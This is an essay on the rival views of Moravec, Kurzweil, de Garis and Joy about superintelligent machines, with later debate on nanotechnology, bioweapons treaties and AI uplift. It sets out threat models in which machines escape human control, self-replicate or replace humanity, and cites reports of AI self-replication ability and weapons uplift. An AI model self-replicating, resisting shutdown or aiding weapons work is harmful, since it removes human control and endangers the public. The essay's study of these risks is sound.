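# Relinquishment, succession, merger and species war: rival accounts of the danger from superintelligent machines before 2008

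## What the writers before 2008 agreed on

A superintelligence is a machine or system of machines that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Between the late 1980s and 2008, several computer scientists and inventors argued that such machines would probably arrive in the twenty-first century, and asked what would become of people. Hans Moravec expected machines to succeed humanity and welcomed this. Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with them. Hugo de Garis predicted a war among humans over whether to build them, and Bill Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work while they still could.

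Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first of the four to publish a book on the subject, *Mind Children* (1988). *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* followed in 1999. De Garis's paper *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in 1989, appeared in a philosophy journal in 1990. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is de Garis's name for a machine vastly more intelligent than people. De Garis later led brain-building projects in Japan and China, and published a book, *The Artilect War*, in 2005. Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

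Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, came to the subject through Kurzweil and Moravec. In the autumn of 1998, Joy talked with Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference and left with part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. Reading it made Joy more uneasy, and Moravec's *Robot* added to the unease. *Wired* published the resulting essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, in April 2000.

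Samuel Butler was the first of these writers to argue that people were breeding their own successors by steadily improving their machines, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He thought the machines' supremacy was only a question of time, and ended with a satirical call for "war to the death" against every one of them. In the 1960s I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines without human help, and in 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described a coming "singularity", a runaway change set off by minds greater than ours, as Kurzweil recounted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

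The standard case for AI risk has since become a different one, based on goal misspecification. This is the danger that a capable machine pursues a goal that differs from what its makers wanted because they stated or trained it imperfectly. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, imagined an owner giving a machine of human ability orders such as "make more robots". That order doesn't specify when to stop or which materials people need for something else, so a machine much cleverer than its owner could carry it out to the letter with ruinous results. The harm would come from a badly written order, without malice or any fight among humans. None of the four rested their main conclusion on a mistake of that kind.

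### The brain in operations per second

These writers agreed that computers would soon perform as many operations per second as a human brain, and that human-like intelligence would follow. This view was once unusual. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s a mainframe could not manage even simple two-camera vision in real time. He concluded that the machine was hopelessly slow, but his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory.

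To estimate how slow computers were compared with the brain, Moravec started from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. According to Moravec's 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, the retina detects edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, making some ten detections a second in each. Moravec knew from long experience of writing vision programs for robots that one such detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions a second (10⁹) for the retina, which can be scaled up to estimate the whole brain. In 1993 Moravec put the whole brain at ten trillion operations a second (10¹³), which was then the power of ten thousand supercomputers.

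De Garis instead estimated the brain's processing rate by counting its parts in *The Artilect War*, a paper that condenses the 2005 book of the same name. The brain has about 100 billion neurons (10¹¹), each neuron connects to roughly ten thousand others (10⁴), and each connection, or synapse, carries at most about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these figures gives a maximum of about 10¹⁶ bits a second.

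De Garis focused on the machine's speed. He extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until one atom stored one bit, which he expected by about 2020. An object that fits in the hand would then hold a trillion trillion (10²⁴) bits. If each atom can switch in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second, the object performs 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ flips a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵². The hand-held device would be 10²⁴ times as fast as the brain, and the asteroid-sized artilect 10³⁶ times as fast.

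These are the least reliable figures in the literature. The year 2020 passed without a one-bit-per-atom computer. The comparison also mixes units, since flipping one atom is a much smaller event than an arithmetic operation, and probably smaller than whatever a synapse does with a signal. But the gap is so wide that these faults hardly matter. If the hand-held figure were ten billion times smaller, the device would still be a hundred trillion times faster than the brain. The comparison would fail if the device proved impossible to build. De Garis also granted that speed alone would not make the device intelligent. The supercomputers of the day were already close to 10¹⁶ and were not intelligent by human standards.

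Kurzweil used de Garis's method with different inputs. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Joy did not do this calculation. He assumed that molecular electronics would keep Moore's law going for another thirty years, making computers a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, and judged this enough "to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". A millionfold gain is twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months, and is also the gap Moravec had found between a typical personal computer of 1999 and a brain. Joy's date therefore adds no independent support to theirs.

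All four expected machines to go straight past the human level. Kurzweil's reason was that machines can copy what they learn. A person who learns French cannot transfer the skill to anyone else, but what one computer learns can be copied to a billion others. De Garis argued that signals travel about a million times faster in electronics than in nerves, and that a machine could redesign itself while the architecture of the human brain stays fixed.

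### Why the estimates differ

Between 1993 and 1999, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Both estimates scaled up from the retina, which he put at a billion. The earlier one scaled by the number of neurons, and the later one by size, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, which gives 75 trillion, and Moravec rounded up to 100 trillion. But Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a chapter of *Robot*, gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by those counts would yield 10¹², not 10¹³. The same retina figure can therefore give a trillion, ten trillion or 100 trillion for the brain, depending on the scaling method.

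De Garis and Kurzweil agree by luck, because two differences in their assumptions nearly cancel. De Garis assumed ten times as many connections per neuron as Kurzweil, who assumed twenty times as many events per connection.

The most careful later attempt at these sums came from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, found fault with both methods. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina does such things as anticipate movement and adapt to changes of light. Neural-network models that predict its output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second for the retina alone, although Carlsmith doubted that they need so many. The factor for scaling from retina to brain ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one goes by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. The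 method of counting parts had used firing rates of 200 times a second (Kurzweil) and 10 times a second (de Garis), but real neurons seem to fire between once every ten seconds and once a second on average. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations for each signal that crosses a synapse, plus something for each neuron's "decision" to fire. This gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and Carlsmith's best guess was that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough.

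That guess falls between Moravec's last figure and Kurzweil's, so their estimates held up better than their methods gave reason to expect. The question is still unsettled. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ with a hundredfold spread and notes that including the processing inside each neuron's branches and the slower chemical signals raises the total by orders of magnitude.

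Much of the disagreement is about what "matching the brain" means. A machine that copies how a brain works needs far more computation than one that only performs as well as a brain. Kurzweil made this distinction in the appendix to *The Singularity is Near*, which gives 10¹⁶ for reproducing what each region of the brain does and 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection in some detail. Estimates for full emulation vary even more. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ from a 2008 study and calls the requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

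Kurzweil answered that when computing power doubles every year, an estimate that is ten times too low delays the forecast by little more than three years, and one that is a thousand times too low delays it by ten. The arithmetic is right, and it explains why none of these writers worried much about an error of a factor of ten. But the forecast is safe only while the doubling continues and the errors are modest. The range for emulation spans fifteen orders of magnitude, or about fifty doublings, which would take half a century at Kurzweil's pace and a century if each doubling takes two years.

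### What a count of operations leaves out

Memory is the easiest omission to fix, and Moravec did so. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which is roughly in proportion to its speed by the standards of ordinary computers. Moving the data is harder to account for. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, which had so many connections that storing their strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

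Software is the larger gap. Both Moravec and Kurzweil acknowledged it, and Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Kurzweil expected researchers to get the software by scanning a brain slice by slice, and later from the inside with robots the size of blood cells, then reproducing its design. Moravec put more faith in building gradually more capable robots, following the path of animal evolution.

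The software eventually came largely from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a neural network until it performs a task well. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith cited an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The older estimates count only the computing needed to run the system. In his 1998 chapter, Moravec described big computers at the factory working through large training sets and robots receiving copies of the result, but he left the computing for that stage out of his estimate.

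Computers have already reached the estimated speed of the brain without the software for human-level intelligence. In 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost around a billion dollars, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That equals twenty brains by Kurzweil's estimate and four thousand by Moravec's, but no machine had the general ability of one person. Moravec had addressed this objection in 1998, when supercomputers were already approaching the brain's estimated speed. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one human when "inexpensive original-model humans" were plentiful, and that progress would come when computing power was cheap enough for researchers to use every day. This is a reasonable defence, but it turns his forecast into one about the price of computing power.

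### The dates, seen from 2026

| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| de Garis, writing in 1989 | artilects | 20 to 50 years on, so 2009 to 2039 |
| Moravec, 1993 | robots with human-level reasoning | 2030 to 2040 |
| Moravec, 1999 | a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities | by 2040 |
| Joy, 2000 | an intelligent robot | possible by 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | a brain's computing power for $1,000 | about 2020 to 2023 |

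Kurzweil later predicted in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), an article for *Scientific American*, that researchers would largely master the software by 2029.

Moravec's forecast of computing prices was much more accurate than Kurzweil's. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations a second by 2020 or 2030, and Carlsmith noted that a $10,000 graphics processor in 2020 managed up to ten times that. At the same price per operation, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ operations a second, roughly one two-thousandth of the 2 × 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil had predicted for around then.

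The forecast dates for machine ability have held up better than the hardware estimates behind them. As of December 2026, AI systems solve mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. For reasoning, a forecast of 2030 or 2040 no longer looks rash, and in some fields it was too cautious. By Moravec's own test the forecast is still open, because robots have fallen well behind. Moravec expected general-purpose household robots as intelligent as lizards by 2010, and they did not arrive. In 1993 Moravec had remarked that programs that reasoned like college students coexisted with robots that took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec attributed this to evolution, since animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, while humans have had perhaps a hundred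 thousand to practise abstract thought. That explanation still fits today's systems, which reason well but mostly run in data centres and have no bodies.

The four agreed about the hardware, but they disagreed about who or what was dangerous, how bad the outcome would be, and what to do. Joy feared small groups of people with technologies that copy themselves, and de Garis feared armies of humans as much as the artilects they would fight over. Moravec thought the pressure would come from economic competition, even if nobody intended harm, and Kurzweil doubted that humans and machines would be separate sides. Moravec could describe the end of humanity as we know it as children outgrowing their parents, but Joy considered it extinction. Moravec looked to laws and taxes on robot companies, and Kurzweil wanted to restrict certain designs but continue the research. De Garis, who admitted to being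 torn, used to ask his audience to vote on the question at the end of a lecture, and the vote was usually close to even. Joy thought that scientists should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge altogether.

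## Joy's case that some technologies are too dangerous to develop

The passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that troubled Joy most describes two possible futures for a society whose machines do everything better than people. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without ever handing over power or having it seized. Eventually the system is too complicated for any human to run, and switching it off "would amount to suicide". In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. It might kill everybody else, shrink the population by lowering the birth rate, or look after people kindly and engineer them to be content with the life of a domestic animal.

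When he turned the page, Joy learned that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He began handing friends the book and watching them find out who had written the passage. He also tried passages from Moravec's *Robot* on them, including one comparing people with species that died out when stronger competitors arrived. Joy flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This was no reassurance against Kaczynski's argument, which was that people would lose control by gradually getting used to things.

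The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* noted in March 2000 that sensationalists had seized on the Kaczynski quotation, although Joy's thesis was about something else and his argument does not depend on the quotation.

### The argument in five premises

Joy did not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy shortened to GNR, differ from earlier weapons because their products can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one released organism or device can become many.
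2. Using these technologies takes knowledge and does not take large facilities or rare raw materials. Individuals and small groups could therefore cause destruction that once took a state. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".
3. Companies develop the technologies for profit and in competition with one another, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. Nobody makes money by publicising the dangers.
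4. Defensive shields are either unachievable in the time available or about as dangerous as the things they would stop.
5. Escape into space would abandon most people, and the danger might follow the rest.

Joy concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

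Joy used his premises about copying, knowledge and commerce to argue that the danger was new, and his premises about shields and space to argue against other ways of dealing with it. The second argument depends on considering all the serious alternatives, and Joy considered only a few. He gave ordinary regulation one pessimistic sentence in a footnote, and he did not consider safety rules that scientists impose on themselves or a public refusal to buy the products. His best critics began with those omissions.

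### Two different fears about robots

One of Joy's two worries about robots was that they could copy themselves out of control, which doesn't require intelligence. Joy's essay includes the remark that a replicator able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass.

The other was a robotic "replacement species". Once an intelligent robot existed, Joy thought, it would be only "a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves. The robots' intelligence matters much more here than their wishes, because it makes them better competitors for land, energy and materials. Suppose that one line of robots spends part of its output on human welfare, while another spends nothing on it and so makes 10 per cent more copies in each generation. After a hundred generations the second line outnumbers the first by almost 14,000 to one, although no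 robot in either line wished people any harm. The fear also depends on the assumption that no rule the makers build into the robots survives repeated copying. Joy touched on this only in passing, when he mentioned the runaway robots of science fiction.

For the same reason, an objection Joy heard in the hotel bar does not answer either fear. The philosopher John Searle told Kurzweil that people could not become robots or fuse with them, because robots could not be conscious. But a machine without consciousness can still copy itself and outcompete people for resources.

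### The odds that Joy cited

Joy cited two estimates of the chance of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. By Kurzweil's estimate, the risk could be as high as just under 50 per cent, which is above Leslie's minimum.

Leslie's estimate comes from his book *The End of the World* (1996). According to Joy's footnote, Leslie thought the risk substantially higher for anyone who accepts the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which holds that people should hesitate to believe that they live exceptionally early in human history. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, and that humanity will either die out after 200 billion births or flourish and reach 200 trillion. A random human has one chance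 in two of being among the first 100 billion if the end comes early, and one chance in 2,000 if it comes late. Being among the first 100 billion therefore favours the early end by a factor of a thousand. Someone who initially gave the early end a 1 per cent chance should now give it about 91 per cent.

Leslie himself wrote that the argument only revises the estimates people already have, so the starting figure still has to come from judgement about particular dangers. Joy did not say how Kurzweil reached his figure, and gave no date for either estimate. He also mentioned that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would destroy the world by setting fire to the atmosphere. Other physicists could check that calculation, and Edward Teller, who had first raised the worry, later said he could dismiss it entirely. Nobody has a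 comparable calculation for a designed plague or a robot species, so Leslie's 30 per cent rests on his own judgement.

### Gray goo and the assembler dispute

Nanotechnology caused the longest technical argument of the three technologies. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", devices that would build things by positioning molecules and could therefore build more assemblers. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem. Joy doubted that nanotechnology would work any time soon until a physicist told him in 1999 that molecular electronics was now practical. He then judged the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years".

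The claim that this would take only days rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a device has the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, and that it and its copies each replicate every hour. The dry mass of all life on Earth is very roughly a trillion tonnes, or 10¹⁸ grams. Matching it would take 10³⁰ devices, which is about 100 doublings, or a little over four days. The calculation assumes that the copies never run short of material or energy, and that they work outside a laboratory.

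Richard Smalley, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1996, thought assemblers would not work anywhere. In a 2001 article he argued that an assembler must control the neighbouring atoms to put one atom in place, and that its "fingers", made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, so an atom that bonded to a finger would not come off at the right spot. Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the letters that followed and named Joy's essay as one of two notable ways the darker side of the field had reached the public.

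Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and he pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, need no fingers either. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and cannot make steel, silicon or titanium. He argued that a replicator that depended on water would have the limits and vulnerabilities of a living thing, and one that did without water would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded people for centuries. Drexler then described a dry factory, with tiny conveyors and positioning devices under computer control. Smalley ended by saying that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that very few reactions would be reliable enough for such a factory.

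Neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to a working device, though Drexler had theory and simulations. Joy's twenty-year forecast passed in 2020 without an assembler, so Smalley's doubts have held up better. But Joy's fear of gray goo loses support whichever man was right about the chemistry. If Smalley was right, the dry replicator is impossible and the wet one is a kind of germ, so the danger belongs under genetics. If Drexler was right, the useful technology is a factory, which he insisted contained "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".

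Drexler went further in 2004, in a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarises the paper's message that non-replicating systems are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules. Drexler still thought runaway replicators were physically possible, though nobody could build one with the tools of the time. But if engineers have no reason to make a free-living replicator on the way to something useful, one is very unlikely to escape through what Joy had called "a simple laboratory accident". Someone might still build one on purpose, but that would be harder than building a non-replicating manufacturing system.

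In 2003 the physicist Freeman Dyson reviewed *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about a murderous swarm of nanorobots, in The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that air drag slows smaller things more, so a flying robot the size of a red blood cell could move at most a tenth of an inch a second. That limit rules out Crichton's swarm but not Drexler's dust, which would travel on the wind.

### Shields, and the example of computer viruses

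Joy's main example of a dangerous shield was another of Drexler's ideas, an artificial immune system of tiny machines that would defend the biosphere against rogue replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere itself, as a body's immune system sometimes attacks the body. This objection is fair for a shield that roams freely through nature, but much weaker for genetics and robotics, to which Joy extended it in a couple of sentences. Vaccines, air filters and laboratories that watch for new diseases have drawbacks, but they are far less dangerous than a plague.

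Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, cited computer viruses as a self-replicating threat that people already lived with. When viruses first appeared, some people feared they would destroy the networks they spread on. The defences improved along with the viruses, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. He acknowledged that computer viruses do not usually kill anyone, but thought this helped his case, because when the harm is small, more people are willing to write viruses and defenders respond less urgently. He expected the response to a lethal threat to be "vastly more intense".

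Fewer people would probably release a lethal germ than a computer virus. But intense effort on defence does not make up for a late start. Antivirus programmers learned from a long series of infections that left the world intact. The owner of a ruined computer can wipe it and begin again, and a software fix travels over the same network as the virus. Medical defences take longer. Suppose an infection begins with one person and doubles every three days, and a vaccine takes 100 days to develop and distribute, which would be very fast. The infection has time for 33 doublings, or 8.6 billion cases, more than the number of people alive. Real epidemics slow down long before that, as people avoid one another and survivors become immune, but the calculation still shows why defences against a new disease have to be ready beforehand. The computer-virus example offers little reassurance that they will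 be.

Joy gave less space to the idea of leaving Earth. He reported that some serious people were already proposing to colonise the galaxy with self-replicating probes that would hop from star to star. He asked who would take responsibility for the majority of humanity left behind, and suspected that humanity's problems would follow the emigrants. He did not mention that the plan itself relied on self-replicating robots, one of the dangers he was warning about.

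### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid 2000). They agreed that the three technologies deserved serious thought, but objected that Joy, like other futurists, had looked at the technology and ignored the society around it. They said he therefore counted "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy.

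Brown and Duguid (2001) used nuclear power as their main precedent in *Don't Count Society Out*. They cited the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat and light every household. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and technical trouble had all got in the way. Brown and Duguid thought the same was happening to genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s but soon met boycotts. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with crops that StarLink had contaminated.

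This counts against Joy's premise about commerce. He treated the profit motive only as speeding up development, but the risk of losing customers can also hold a company back. Still, customer resistance to genetically engineered crops was a weaker restraint than it looked in 2001. American farmers now sow engineered seed on about nine-tenths of their maize and soybean land. Customers can also refuse only what is offered for sale, so they cannot prevent a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. The threat of lawsuits is not an adequate safeguard either because, as Joy noted from an analysis by David Forrest, no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere.

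Brown and Duguid compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued at the end of the eighteenth century that population would outgrow food. Malthus calculated that if population doubled every 25 years, it would grow 256-fold in two centuries while food grew only ninefold. In fact population grew about sixfold and food production kept pace. Brown and Duguid argued that such warnings help prevent what they predict because people act on them. If so, Joy was right to warn people even if his forecast was wrong. In *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, an excerpt published by the Foresight Institute, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that people cannot say even now whether cars have been good or bad on balance, so they can hardly judge in advance which inventions to forgo. This uncertainty is as much a reason to distrust assurances of safety as to distrust bans.

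The parts of Brown and Duguid's reply that relied on the limits of machines in 2000 have not held up. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a robotics conference that year where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale of zero to five. Language models now learn, converse and reason well. Joy also underestimated self-replication in computer networks, which he expected at worst to disable a machine or put a network out of service. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes fast increases in AI models' ability to self-replicate, measured by the British government's AI Security Institute.

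Brown and Duguid's argument that copying depends on surroundings has held up better. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist who had worked with them at Xerox, observed that artificial replicators function only in carefully controlled environments, so people can contain them by controlling those environments. This applies well to nanotechnology and early robots but poorly to germs, which can live in human bodies. Brown and Duguid replied that a virus that kills too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and that human hosts, unlike seaweeds, can organise against it. Neither check is complete, because a virus can pass from person to person before it makes anyone seriously ill.

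Dyson accepted more of the danger than they did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, he and Joy had debated whether technology was out of control. In The New York Review of Books he agreed that the dangers were real and came from knowledge itself, but he rejected the remedy as censorship of science. When biologists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a halt, and laboratories everywhere stopped such experiments for ten months while two international conferences worked out guidelines. The guidelines banned the most dangerous experiments, and Dyson counted no serious health hazards in 25 years from the experiments they allowed. He also cited John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), which argued to Parliament against the licensing of books. Milton wanted the authorities to punish harmful books after publication and never to block them beforehand,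 and Dyson suggested replacing the word "book" with "experiment".

Dyson's two examples conflict. The biologists did what Milton had told Parliament not to do, since they stopped experiments before anyone came to harm and ruled some out in advance. Dyson could answer that scientists who restrain themselves are not censors. But Singer and Berg had to persuade one profession, at a time when relatively few laboratories could do the work, and Joy's premises about knowledge and commerce imply that many more people would need persuading. Milton's rule also assumes that someone will survive to punish those responsible. Dyson's parallel for irreversible harm was the religious wars of the seventeenth century, which devastated Germany but did not make its recovery impossible.

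### Knowledge and biology in 2026

Joy wrote that "knowledge alone" would be enough to use the new technologies, which sounded like his wildest exaggeration. He had in mind Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist makes a plague to avenge the senseless killing of his family, and he observed that it was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician, not a molecular biologist. Kurzweil agreed with Joy on this point. He expected ordinary biotechnology laboratories to be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against sceptics in public debates.

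Taken literally, the remark is false, because making a germ also takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Joy partly conceded this when he explained why the United States gave up biological weapons. He wrote that creating them takes an enormous effort, but that others can then easily duplicate them. A better version of his premise would be that dangerous knowledge takes much effort and money to produce but almost none to copy, so each advance reduces the skill and money the next person needs.

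Language models speed up that process. In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one AI model, Anthropic treats the model as able to help significantly with making known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This precautionary assessment does not show that anyone has made a weapon this way.

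The evidence best fits Joy's premise about knowledge, although he feared lone individuals most and Anthropic is most concerned about groups that already have resources. It also fits his premise about copying, since germs replicate without nanotechnology. His premise about commerce fits in part. A company sells the product that spreads the knowledge, but it also publishes an account of the danger, which Joy thought nobody had a motive to do. His premise about shields fits worst, because a model's safeguards are a kind of shield and, even if they sometimes fail, they are far less dangerous than a plague.

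Researchers still dispute how much a lack of hands-on skill protects against misuse. In a 2025 trial, chatbots gave novices little help with the laboratory steps for recovering a virus from its genetic material, which could mean that practical experience was the barrier. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the participants' transcripts that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, whereas models from 2026 are more accurate. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience was never much of a defence, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

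## Whether a dangerous technology can be given up

Joy used "relinquishment" to mean that everyone stops developing a technology and pursuing the knowledge behind it, with no date for starting again. Other policies are milder. Regulation lets the work continue under rules. A pause stops the work until some date or condition, as when biologists in the 1970s put off certain gene-splicing experiments until a conference had agreed on safeguards. A ban on one product leaves the rest of the field alone. Joy wanted to act earlier than a product ban would, before anybody knows how to make the dangerous thing.

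Joy wrote of giving up "certain" technologies but never listed them. He cannot have meant all of genetic engineering, because he thought rice with built-in vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. Not listing them weakens his proposal. He observed that relinquishment is harder to verify the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and inspectors cannot tell the two apart until someone has defined what is forbidden.

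### Joy's grounds for hope

Joy's main evidence that a dangerous technology could be given up was the United States' decision in November 1969 to end its offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. He saw the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as the same decision written into treaties. He thought countries might get into the habit of giving up dangerous technologies if they went on to abolish nuclear weapons.

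Joy also knew of a failed attempt at what he considered a form of relinquishment. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that countries hand their atomic weapons work to an international agency. The UN never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union exploded its own atomic bomb in 1949.

Joy admitted that his proposal would be harder to enforce than controls on nuclear weapons. Nuclear work could be separated fairly well into civil and military uses, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are harder to separate in this way, and companies all over the world would be doing the work. Inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report violations even if they suffered for it. Companies would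 have to open their secrets to inspectors, presumably in return for new kinds of protection for their inventions. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

He wanted a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons", but much larger. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had one. Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. According to Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), diplomats in Geneva were still arguing about verification in August 2026, after 50 working days of talks in the latest round. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who in 2023 confirmed the destruction of the last stockpile declared by any member. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

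### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while preparing to break it. According to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the convention in April 1972. The programme became illegal when the convention came into force in 1975. It grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

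American and Soviet negotiators had made this easier by striking a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the British draft of the treaty. The Soviet government also had good cover in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like part of the civilian drug industry but secretly reported to the military (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*).

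Western governments got their proof of the programme from the director of a major Soviet laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it did and promised to close it. Russia agreed that year to let outsiders into its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. Joy mentioned none of this, although he wrote eight years after Yeltsin's admission.

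Without inspection, a country that has given up a weapon looks the same as one that only claims to have done so. The United States really had stopped its biological weapons work, but it had no way to prove this, which left it open to false claims that the work continued. According to Zilinskas, Soviet biologists who wanted money for genetic engineering told the Politburo that the Americans were doing similar weapons work, and Soviet military intelligence seemed to confirm it. The biologists did not care much about weapons, but they knew that "playing the military card" would get them the funds. For a time the FBI and the US Army had even sent Moscow the same false story through a double agent, though Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that this did not sway the Soviet decision.

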